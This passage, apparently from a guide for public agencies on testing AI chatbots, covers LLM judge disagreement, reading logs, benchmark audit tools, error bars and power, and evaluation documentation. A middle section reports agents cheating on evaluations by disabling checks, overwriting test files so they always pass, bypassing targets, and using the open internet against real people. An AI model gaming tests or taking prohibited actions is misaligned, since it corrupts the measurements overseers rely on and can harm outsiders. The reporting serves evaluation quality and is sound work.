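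In the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), disagreement between the judges and the annotators varied by language, from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. Both judges were stricter than the annotators in Mandarin Chinese, so a correction worked out in another language could have made the Mandarin results worse.

Some of the disagreements were about what counted as a failure. When an agent started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for going along with part of the request, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. Other disagreements came from mistakes by the judges, such as classing a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The first version of the judges' instructions had also led them to flag some successful outcomes as failures, because it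 described only ways to fail. The organisers rewrote it to define passes as well.

These percentages are a rough guide to two judges from 2025 and should not be read as a general error rate for LLM judges. The exercise used 156 tasks per language and a single run of each model. The second judge's developer claims support only for English. The human annotators sometimes disagreed, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Newer judges may well do better, but an agency would have to make its own comparison to know whether one is good enough for advice on benefits.

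### Running a small batch and reading the logs

Before the first run, the agency must check that the test is safe to run. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, some agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations used the open internet to act against real people and organisations.

The agency might then run 20 tasks with a weak model, a strong model and an agent that does nothing. Twenty tasks are too few to estimate a score, since chance affects the result too much, but enough to show whether the software works on the agency's own machines. A small batch can reveal missing packages, limits on how often the software may call an outside service, and data left over from one task that affects the next. It will probably miss faults that appear in only a few tasks or under heavy use.

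The batch also shows whether the test still works, which a builder's demonstration from two years ago would not. The web-browsing section of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, sends agents to live websites. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined it, changes to those websites had broken 13 of its 46 tasks, making a leading open-source agent's score 28 percentage points too low.

Odd patterns in the results are also worth checking. If every model fails an easy task, the task may be impossible, and a model that succeeds only on hard tasks may have found a shortcut. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. When agents kept passing one type of attack in trial runs, the researchers found that the agents could reach the target server directly, without attacking anything. Success rates fell by 10% after the researchers closed that route.

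Reviewers can usually tell from the logs, but not from the score, whether a chatbot gave bad advice or could not open the case file. In the cybersecurity part of the joint exercise, AISI and its partners read two models' logs and found that faults in the virtual machines had affected 13–40% of the tasks the models failed. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, and a stronger model might have worked around the faults, but the reported success rates may be too low.

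Reviewers can also use logs to check whether two organisations ran the same test. NIST's AI office, then called CAISI, had run SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, with internet access, while other evaluators had run it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the office learned this by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not specify which set-up to use. However, reviewers cannot use logs to find errors in steps that the software did not record.

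### Successes by an unintended route

Reviewers tend to read the logs of failures because failures need explaining, but the logs of successes need reading too. For example, if the chatbot can open the folder containing the simulated claimant's script, it can read the hidden facts instead of asking about them. The final record and the advice would both be correct, and the agency would wrongly conclude that the chatbot asks good questions.

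*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes what NIST's AI office found when it searched its old logs for cheating. They define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition applies whether or not the model intended to cheat. In some cases the model had found information that gave the answer away, such as a published walkthrough of a security puzzle. In others it had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task, for example by disabling the checks in a coding problem. NIST considers the problem particularly acute for agents, because a system that can run code can reach a result in many ways that the task's designer did not foresee.

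Spot checks are a poor way to look for rare cheating. On the office's version of CVE-Bench, at least 4.8% of logs contained a success that came from cheating, compared with at least 0.3% on Cybench, another cybersecurity benchmark. Someone who read 30 random logs would have about a 77% chance of seeing a case at the first rate, but only about a 9% chance at the second.

Even a rare loophole matters if it would let a system pass everything. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without completing any of them by overwriting the test files with ones that always pass. An agency also cannot assume that models won't try to exploit loopholes. In 2026, AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks, and all five tried shortcuts or prohibited actions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model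 tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

CAISI had language models read every log, and people checked what the models flagged. It deliberately made the first reviewer models oversensitive, flagging any internet search, so that it could narrow the criteria without missing an entire type of behaviour. The models became more reliable once they had the intended solution to compare with, and CAISI combined the results from several models to reduce the effect of individual mistakes.

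People still have to decide which flagged successes to discount. A chatbot that resolves an enquiry in a way the contractor had not thought of may have shown the ability the agency wants. CAISI once told models not to look up any information about a security flaw beyond what they were given, then realised that human researchers would often download the program's source code to study it. It then allowed this but still banned published analyses of the flaw. Builders can also limit internet access, keep agents away from the files used in scoring, and add checks that agents cannot see, though each restriction makes the test a little less like real use.

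### Using AI models to audit the tasks

Reading all 300 tasks this carefully would take caseworkers a long time. Two tools from 2026 use language models for a first pass.

Auto Benchmark Audit, by Wang and colleagues, uses one agent to download a benchmark and list where each task's instructions, reference solution, tests and other files are. A second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, opens the files and checks each task against a fixed set of criteria. The main criterion is whether a competent person with only the instructions could reliably pass. For each fault, the agent reports the type (instructions, environment or evaluation), how serious it is, which file shows it and how to fix it. The tool can work from the task files alone, but also reading the logs of earlier runs helps it find more major faults.

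The tool examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in nine domains, using only the files. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share with major faults ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

Those are the tool's verdicts, and some of them are wrong. When people reviewed 56 of the major findings, they judged 73% correct by a strict standard and 91% at least partly correct. In a separate sample of 25 from SWE-bench Verified, where the tool had also read logs, 92% were judged correct by the strict standard. The 56 findings came from twelve prominent benchmarks, none of them devoted to safety or medicine, the two domains where the tool reported the most faults, so its precision there could be lower. Using an earlier Claude model, the tool found only 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had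 fixed independently, so a task with no findings may still be faulty.

Wang and colleagues report that removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. The appendix labels these changes as percentage points, and its figures for individual systems confirm this. For example, the top system on SWE-bench Verified went from 79.2% to 90.8%, which the paper lists as a gain of 11.6, whereas the relative increase would be almost 15%. The averages appear to come from removing tasks with minor faults as well as major ones. Removing only tasks with major faults raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by about five points.

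A rise in scores does not prove that the removed tasks were faulty. Suppose a system passes 75 of 100 tasks, and an audit removes 20 tasks, 5 of which the system had passed. Its score rises from 75% to 87.5% (70 of 80), whether the 20 tasks were broken or just difficult. The researchers checked whether the tool was just flagging tasks that agents had failed. On most of the benchmarks they compared, it also flagged a fair number that agents had passed. The human review is better evidence that the faults are real.

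How much the faults matter depends on how an agency uses the score. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three systems kept their places when the researchers removed every flagged task. Some lower-ranked systems, often only a point or two apart, moved by as many as eight places. An agency choosing the best system would have made the same choice with or without the flagged tasks, but one with a pass mark of 80% would have rejected the top system on the original tasks and accepted it on the cleaned ones.

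BenchGuard, the second tool, looks for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and computing environment. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed several times. The paper reports 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions name one data file but the reference solution reads a different one. Another task asks for a list of drugs in a standard chemical notation, but the scoring script searches for the drugs' names.

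The researchers also tried BenchGuard on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently revised 17 of these tasks, correcting what the researchers counted as 24 separate issues. BenchGuard found 20 of the 24, or 83.3%, but only by pooling the results of five models. The best single model found 13. The 83.3% figure does not account for false alarms. The five models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates, at a total cost of $14.38. The researchers reviewed the 272 findings that did not match the experts' revisions in less than an hour and were left with five groups that looked like real inconsistencies.

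Tu and colleagues recommend that experts review every finding. For example, all five models flagged a reference solution that drops two biological samples that the instructions never mention. The experts who revised the tasks had let this pass, possibly because they knew of a good scientific reason. Someone who understands the experiment has to decide whether to change the solution or explain the omission in the instructions. The tool's confidence ratings can't replace that review because the researchers have not calibrated them.

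For the benefits test, the caseworkers' time would cost far more than the software. Wang and colleagues put the average cost of an audit at about $0.60 per task, or about $180 for 300 tasks. If the tool reported major faults in a quarter of them, caseworkers would have 75 tasks to check, which would take about 12 hours at ten minutes each. The agency should mix in some unflagged tasks without telling the caseworkers which are which. This would help the agency estimate what the tool had missed and make the caseworkers less likely to accept the tool's findings automatically.

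## How much of a score is chance

Even if an evaluation's tasks are sound and its grader is accurate, its score depends partly on chance. The builder chose the items from many that would have worked equally well, and a model may happen to do well on the ones chosen. Language models also pick their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. An LLM judge varies for the same reason and may pass an answer it failed before. An agency that overlooks this variation could choose one chatbot over another because of chance.

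### The error in a single score

The standard error measures how far a score is likely to be from the value it estimates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the best model on DualChem, the chemistry benchmark on which it scored 67% over 600 items, that gives:

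√(0.67 × 0.33 / 600) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Here that is about 3.8 points, so the interval runs from 63.2% to 70.8%. If many builders each drew 600 items from the larger set and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole set. An agency with a pass mark of 70% could not tell from this score whether the model's accuracy on the whole set reached that mark. Halving the standard error would take four times as many items.

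*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula usually gives error bars that are much too small when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred items. Suppose a benefits chatbot gives no harmful advice in 20 test conversations. The formula puts the standard error at zero, as if the result were certain, but a chatbot that gave harmful advice in one conversation in ten would still have a 12% chance of giving none in 20.

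Similar items also make a score less precise than the formula implies. DROP, a reading benchmark, asks several questions about each passage, and Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested school maths problems made by varying templates. Scores on 100 problems typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to another when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from only ten.

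Suppose the benefits contractor wrote its 300 simulated enquiries as ten versions of each of 30 cases. If each case has m versions, and results on versions of the same case have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.3 the factor is 1.9, and the 300 enquiries provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. The agency should therefore ask how many separate cases a test contains, as well as how many items.

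### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A scores 67% on a 600-item benchmark and model B scores 63%. Their separate 95% intervals overlap, so the result looks like a tie. If the two scores came from different sets of items, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 2.8 points. The interval for A's lead would run from −1.4 to 9.4 points, which includes zero.

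But both models answered the same items, and the item-by-item results contain more information than the totals:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 342 | 60 | 402 |
| A wrong | 36 | 162 | 198 |
| Total | 378 | 222 | 600 |

The models had the same result on 504 items, which contribute nothing to the difference between them. They differed on the other 96 (16%), where A won 60 and B won 36. For a paired comparison like this one, the standard error is:

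√((share of items with different results − difference²) / n) = √((0.16 − 0.04²) / 600) ≈ 0.016

The interval is now 0.8 to 7.2 points, so A's lead is probably real. Pairing helps because items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. An easy set of items raises both scores and leaves the gap between them much the same. The agency needs each model's result on every item to do this calculation, not just the totals.

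Averaging several answers to each item can make a paired comparison even more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows the effect on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With unpaired scores, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing the scores lowered this to 8 points, and averaging as well lowered it to between 2 and 4.

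### Accuracy on these items, or on all such items

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, distinguishes two quantities that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those.

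The benefits agency needs generalized accuracy, because claimants will bring enquiries that are not in the test. Benchmark accuracy is enough when only the test items matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test whose questions are public.

If a builder runs each of n items K times, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the average score, as an estimate of generalized accuracy, is:

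variance = B/n + W/(nK)

B is the variance between items, which is large when the model nearly always succeeds on some items and nearly always fails on others. W is the variance within items, which is large when the model's result on the same item changes from run to run. Repeated runs shrink the W term but do not change the B term. If the score is meant to measure accuracy only on the benchmark's own items, the items are fixed and the B term drops out.

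Suppose B is 0.15 and W is 0.07, which add up to roughly the total variance for a score of 67%. The standard errors, in percentage points, would be:

| Design | For benchmark accuracy | For generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 600 items, 1 run | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 600 items, 5 runs | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 600 items, 20 runs | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,200 items, 1 run | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Running the 600 items twenty times makes the score look very stable but barely improves the estimate of the score on new items. Doubling the number of items improves that estimate more and takes a tenth of the computation, but someone has to write the additional items.

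Benchmark builders sometimes publish error bars that cover only the variation between runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found this on the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line work. Four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models were clearly different under the published intervals, but no pair was after Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold. Agencies should ask which sources of variation a score's margin of error includes.

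W includes random variation in an LLM judge, provided the judge marks every run afresh, but it doesn't include consistent leniency, which repeated runs will reproduce. Messing had three judges mark answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A larger design, with five wordings and eight repetitions, cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%. The study covered only 36 test prompts, so the proportions could be quite different elsewhere, but trying a second judge is probably a better use of money than a tenth run.

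### What a mixed model adds

A plain average counts a success on an easy item the same as a success on a hard one. Keller and colleagues show an alternative, the generalized linear mixed model, which is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It estimates an ability for every AI model and a difficulty for every item, using all the results together. A simple version is:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − item's difficulty

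The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with an ability of 1.0 would have a 67% chance of success on an item of difficulty 0.3, and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.0. The method treats item difficulties as random draws from a wider population, and their spread shows how much scores would change with new items. Testing many models on an item gives good evidence of its difficulty, which makes the estimate for each model more precise.

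The researchers demonstrated the method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a test in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, reports that the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond were close to the plain averages but had narrower intervals. The intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, so two AI models could differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions without differing significantly on similar questions in general.

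The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy. Its intervals for benchmark accuracy were too wide because the formula includes error from the choice of items even when the items are fixed.

The mixed model also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. This may mean that different questions are hard for people and for models, or that some labels are wrong.

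In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On the logic problems, more of the variation was between repeated attempts at the same question. To get a more precise score, a test builder would therefore benefit more from adding questions to the table task and repeating runs of the logic task.

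### Twenty-three runs of one test

A model's score can vary widely between runs of the same benchmark. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, which tests agents that use outside software tools, 23 times with the same 95 tasks, model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), so someone who ran the benchmark once could have reported any of these scores in good faith. The mean was 69.4%, and the standard deviation, the typical distance of a run from the mean, was 5.4 points.

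The scores vary because, on each run, the agent takes different steps, a language model writes new marking criteria for every task, and an LLM judge applies them. Separating these effects would have required marking the same logs repeatedly, which the researchers did not do. They also used the benchmark's default judge, which is weaker than the one its creators recommend and may have made the scores less stable.

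The standard deviation of 5.4 points is slightly higher than expected if the 95 tasks succeeded or failed independently, which would give at most √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95), or 4.7 points. With only 23 runs, the difference could be a coincidence, but something could also have affected many tasks in the same run, such as a tool being unavailable. Spreading repeat runs over several days would make this kind of problem easier to notice.

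Averaging R runs reduces the run-to-run standard error to 5.4/√R, so the number of runs needed is:

R ≥ (5.4 / target error)²

Averaging four runs would bring the error below 3 points, eight runs below 2, and 30 runs below 1. The average would still apply only to these 95 tasks.

Other tests are much steadier. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale over five runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems, ten times for each of twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, and found standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Because the variation differs so much between tests, an agency has to measure it in the test it plans to use. A handful of trial runs will give a rough figure.

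Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, with zero being the least random. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied from run to run at zero, and that one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. An agency that changed the temperature only to get a steadier score might end up testing something that behaves differently from the product it means to buy.

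### Can the test detect a difference that matters?

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if the difference exists. To use it, the agency has to decide how large a difference would change its decision, preferably before it sees any scores.

Suppose the benefits agency already has a chatbot and would pay to replace it only if the new one gave correct advice in at least five more enquiries out of every 100. It plans to run both on 300 independent enquiries, and a small trial suggests that they will get different results on 20% of them. The standard error of the paired difference would be about √(0.20/300), or 2.6 points. The smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time is:

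(1.96 + 0.84) × 2.6 ≈ 7.2 points

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The test would miss a real improvement of five points about half the time, and the agency might then reject a better chatbot because the test found "no significant difference". The agency would need about 630 enquiries to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Repeated runs can substitute for some of the extra items. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 items could detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per item from each model, and 7.5 points with ten. For SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes nine runs of each at the median level of variation, and a one-point difference takes 36. By the same calculation, detecting a five-point difference on LiveMCPBench takes 19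 runs of each model, if both vary as much as the model in the audit. These run counts account only for variation between runs, so they are enough to establish whether one agent is better on those tasks, but not whether it would be better on new ones.

Showing that a harm is rare takes a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of conversations contain harmful advice, the agency would need to check 149 independent conversations and find no harmful advice in any of them. If it found any, it would need more conversations.

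NAAIMES, the international network of public AI institutes that ran the joint testing exercises, recommends checking statistical power when selecting a benchmark. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guide for outside evaluators, also advises balancing the number of items and trials against the budget. If the agency cannot afford enough of either, it can still use the test to detect large differences, but it should not base its choice on a small one.

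### Precise scores from a bad test

Better statistics cannot fix an invalid test, because more runs repeat the same grading errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues also had three experts review the logs of 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official mark on 92 of them (18.5%). On LiveMCPBench they disagreed on 29 of 95. In a task from another of the benchmarks, a customer who was cancelling two reservations asked what the remaining flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader failed it for not including 1628, a total that counted the cancelled flights. The researchers are promoting their own benchmark as an alternative, which is a reason to read the disputed logs before relying on their error rates.

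A wide interval can be a reason to reject a test, though a narrow one is not a reason to adopt it. It makes sense to do a power calculation first, because it takes far less time than having specialists mark 200 conversations.

### Assumptions the agency may be unable to check

An agency without a statistician has to take the assumptions of mixed models on trust. NIST acknowledges that these models need more assumptions than plain averages do, but says they provide some ways to check those assumptions. Most of the experience with a closely related method, item response theory, comes from human exams, where thousands of people may sit the same paper. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more items, and that the AI models' abilities may fall into clusters. Wang cites two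 earlier studies in which the method worked poorly on language models.

Even so, public bodies already use these methods. CAISI used an approach inspired by item response theory to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was about eight months behind the leading models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed a related framework, *HiBayES*, at the UK's AI Security Institute. Some evidence supports this framework. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that methods that ignored the grouping of results gave biased estimates and could make AI models look different when they were not. Statistical models of the HiBayES type gave the most stable estimates on an agentic benchmark.

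The agency can avoid settling this dispute by asking the contractor for both the mixed model's estimate and the plain average, with the average's standard error adjusted for any related items. If both lead to the same decision, the mixed model's extra assumptions matter little. If only the mixed model shows a significant difference, the agency should collect more data or have a statistician examine the result before acting on it.

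Both methods assume that the items are like a random draw from the wider class, as enquiries sampled from the helpline's records would be. Neither can correct for the bias that results if a contractor wrote only the enquiries that came to mind.

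## What documentation an outside checker needs

An outside checker cannot tell from a score whether a contractor drew its test enquiries from the helpline's records or wrote whichever ones came to mind, so someone must have documented how the contractor chose them. Most of the other checks also depend on documentation, such as item-by-item results and an LLM judge's instructions.

### The records to ask for

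Documentation of the method describes the evaluation itself, whoever runs it. It should answer these questions:

- Purpose and construct: What decision is the test meant to inform, and what does it claim to measure?
- Origin of the items: Who wrote them, when, from what material, and how did they choose them?
- Review of the items: Who checked the questions and answers, and what did they change or remove?
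- Grading: What counts as a success, and what exact instructions do the graders follow?
- Known limits: What should nobody use the test for?

Documentation of a run describes one occasion on which someone used the method:

- Model version and provider: Exactly which model did the evaluator test, and through whose service?
- Prompts, settings and limits: What did the model see, which tools did it have, and how long could it work?
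- Code version: Which software ran the test and calculated the score?
- Full logs: What happened on each item?
- Discarded runs: How many times did the evaluator run the test, and why did they report this run?
- Exclusions: Which items or answers did the evaluator leave out, and when did they decide to?
- Funding and conflicts of interest: Who paid for the test and the run, and who gains from a high score?

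An outside checker needs a record of the run, however well the method is documented. A protocol might allow 30 messages per conversation when the evaluator actually allowed 50, and the checker could learn this only from that record.

Some of these fields record details that seem minor but can change a score. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of LLaMA 65B, which evaluators scored at both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, because they ran the test with different software. If an LLM marked the answers, the record should also include its prompt and model version, as *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends.

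Evaluators need to document trial runs too, because they often adjust prompts or marking instructions after seeing early results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to note what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. Without this record, an outsider can't tell whether the evaluator fixed a fault in the test or kept adjusting it until the score looked right.

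### Filling in "82% accuracy"

Suppose the benefits agency has decided to pilot a chatbot only if at least 80% of claimants would get correct advice. A contractor's report consists of one line: "The chatbot achieved 82% accuracy." The agency asks for the missing fields and gets these answers:

| Field | What the contractor adds | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and construct | The share of simulated claimants who get correct advice | None: this is what the agency wants to know |
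| Items | 320 enquiries, each based on a different helpline record; two specialists checked the answers | None |
| Exclusions | 20 enquiries in which the chatbot timed out | The score falls to 77% if these count as failures |
| Discarded runs | Four: the contractor ran the test five times and reported the best run | The average is 74%, counting timeouts as failures |
| Limits | 30 messages per conversation; the agency's website will allow ten | The average is 68% if advice has to arrive within ten messages |
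| Code version | The same for all five runs | None |
| Grader | An LLM judge, with its instructions attached; nobody compared it with specialists | Unknown: the true figure could be higher or lower |
| Model version and provider | A larger model than the one in the contractor's price quotation | Unknown until the contractor tests the right model |
| Funding | The contractor built the test and earns a fee if the agency adopts the chatbot | None on the figure, but a reason to check it against the logs |

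The reported run had 246 correct answers, which is 82% of the 300 enquiries that the contractor kept and 77% of all 320. The agency should use the lower figure, because a claimant whose conversation times out gets no advice. Across all five runs, the chatbot answered 1,188 of 1,600 enquiries correctly, or 74%. According to the logs, 100 of those answers came after the tenth message, and excluding them leaves 1,088, or 68%. The 68% is rough, because a chatbot with a limit of ten messages might reach the correct answer sooner.

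The contractor's 82% came from its best run, after exclusions. The agency could correct for the exclusions and discarded runs with a few totals, but it needed the logs to see the effect of the message limit. The model version matters most, because recalculating one model's result cannot produce a result for another.

A missing comparison can also hide a real difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version that required picking a single correct answer, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran its recommended version, in which models must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The question sets also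 differed slightly, so the format may not fully explain the change in results. But because OpenAI had recorded the format, readers could reinterpret its result when the harder version came out.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests. Including human scores would have changed how readers saw the results. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison probably overstates Gemini's performance relative to the experts.

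### Formats for reporting

An agency doesn't have to design its own form, since researchers have published several, each for a different part of the record.

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for documenting a benchmark's purpose, data, annotation, scoring and limitations, with a field for uses that would misrepresent it. A builder who wrote "not evidence that claimants can use the chatbot without a caseworker" in that field would save the benefits agency a lot of work. The researchers interviewed ten benchmark users, and more than half independently asked for example items, which the template lacked.

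Every Eval Ever documents individual evaluation runs in a machine-readable format. Each record covers who ran the evaluation, how they accessed the model, the settings and the results, with an optional file for the model's output on each item. It also notes whether a higher score is better, since 0.31 might be a good score for toxicity but a poor one for programming. The collection covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, but many fields are empty. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23% of records gave the temperature and 27% gave the service that ran the model.

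STREAM is a standard for the reports that developers publish about new models, and so far covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria, which they revised after feedback from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover the threat, how the test was built, how evaluators drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, how it compared with people, and how the results were interpreted. The report itself must contain the information, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

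Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met fully or partly by at least one report, but no report met the other seven. For example, none included a sample question or described what results would prove its conclusions wrong. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, so other reports from that time were probably worse.

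An Audit Card is a template for reporting who carried out an evaluation, what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 against this template. Only three gave details of the evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those three mostly described the people hired for human comparisons. Seven specified the evaluators' access and resources. None stated what would make its results out of date, such as further training of the model.

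*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, June 2026) puts documentation of an evaluation's method and its runs in one place. It combines run data from Every Eval Ever with automatically generated benchmark cards and public catalogues of models. Readers can choose a detailed view for researchers or a plain-language summary for regulators and other policy staff. A temperature setting listed as missing in the detailed view appears in the summary as a note that nobody documented how the model was prompted.

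| Format | What it documents | Whom it serves | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards | The method | People choosing a benchmark | Individual runs |
| Every Eval Ever | One run, with optional item-level results | Researchers and auditors comparing results | Whether the test suits a decision |
| STREAM | Method and results in a developer's report | Developers and outside reviewers | Subjects other than chemistry and biology |
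| Audit Cards | The evaluators, their access and their independence | Readers deciding how far to trust an audit | Technical details specific to each kind of test |
| Evaluation Cards | Published data on methods, runs and models | Researchers and policy staff | Decisions made before the run |

For the benefits test, a BenchmarkCard and an Every Eval Ever record with item-level results would cover most of the technical fields. The agency would still need answers to the Audit Cards questions about payment and independence, which matter a lot when the contractor also sells the chatbot.

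### How complete public records are

Ghosh and colleagues based Evaluation Cards on a systematic review and registered their plan for it in advance. They found 748 candidate papers and kept 52 that were published between 2020 and 2025 and proposed practices or reporting standards for AI evaluation. Two reviewers independently extracted and classified 730 recommendations, with high agreement (at least 0.865 on scales where 1 is perfect). They then sorted the recommendations into five groups: design, preparation, execution, later maintenance, and reporting.

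The researchers also interviewed people who run evaluations or use them in policy work. The abstract mentions 10 interviews, while the methods section lists 12 interviewees from nine organisations. The researchers found them through their own networks, and most were in North America. The interviews shaped four signals on the cards: whether someone could rerun the evaluation, how complete its documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable.

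The researchers then applied the cards to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the body of the paper). Of the 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed for a rerun. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both developers and independent evaluators, developers filled in none of the basic fields, compared with an average of 16.6% for independent evaluators.

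The median benchmark had information in three of the 28 documentation fields that the researchers checked, or 10.7%. This is a weak measure of how well builders document their benchmarks, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching benchmark card and the median falls among those without one. Among benchmarks with results for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with cards and 11% for the rest. A benchmark's own paper may contain much that never reached the database, so an agency should check the paper before concluding that the documentation doesn't exist.

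Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported comparable scores on the same metric, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%). For example, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models.

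The 51.9% is not an error rate, because the threshold makes no allowance for chance, which can easily produce a gap of that size on a small benchmark. Some of the "different" scores may also come from different tests, since the software that matches benchmark names was right for 77.4% of a sample of 200. An agency that finds two conflicting scores should compare the model versions and settings before deciding that either is wrong.

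### Before the run: preregistration

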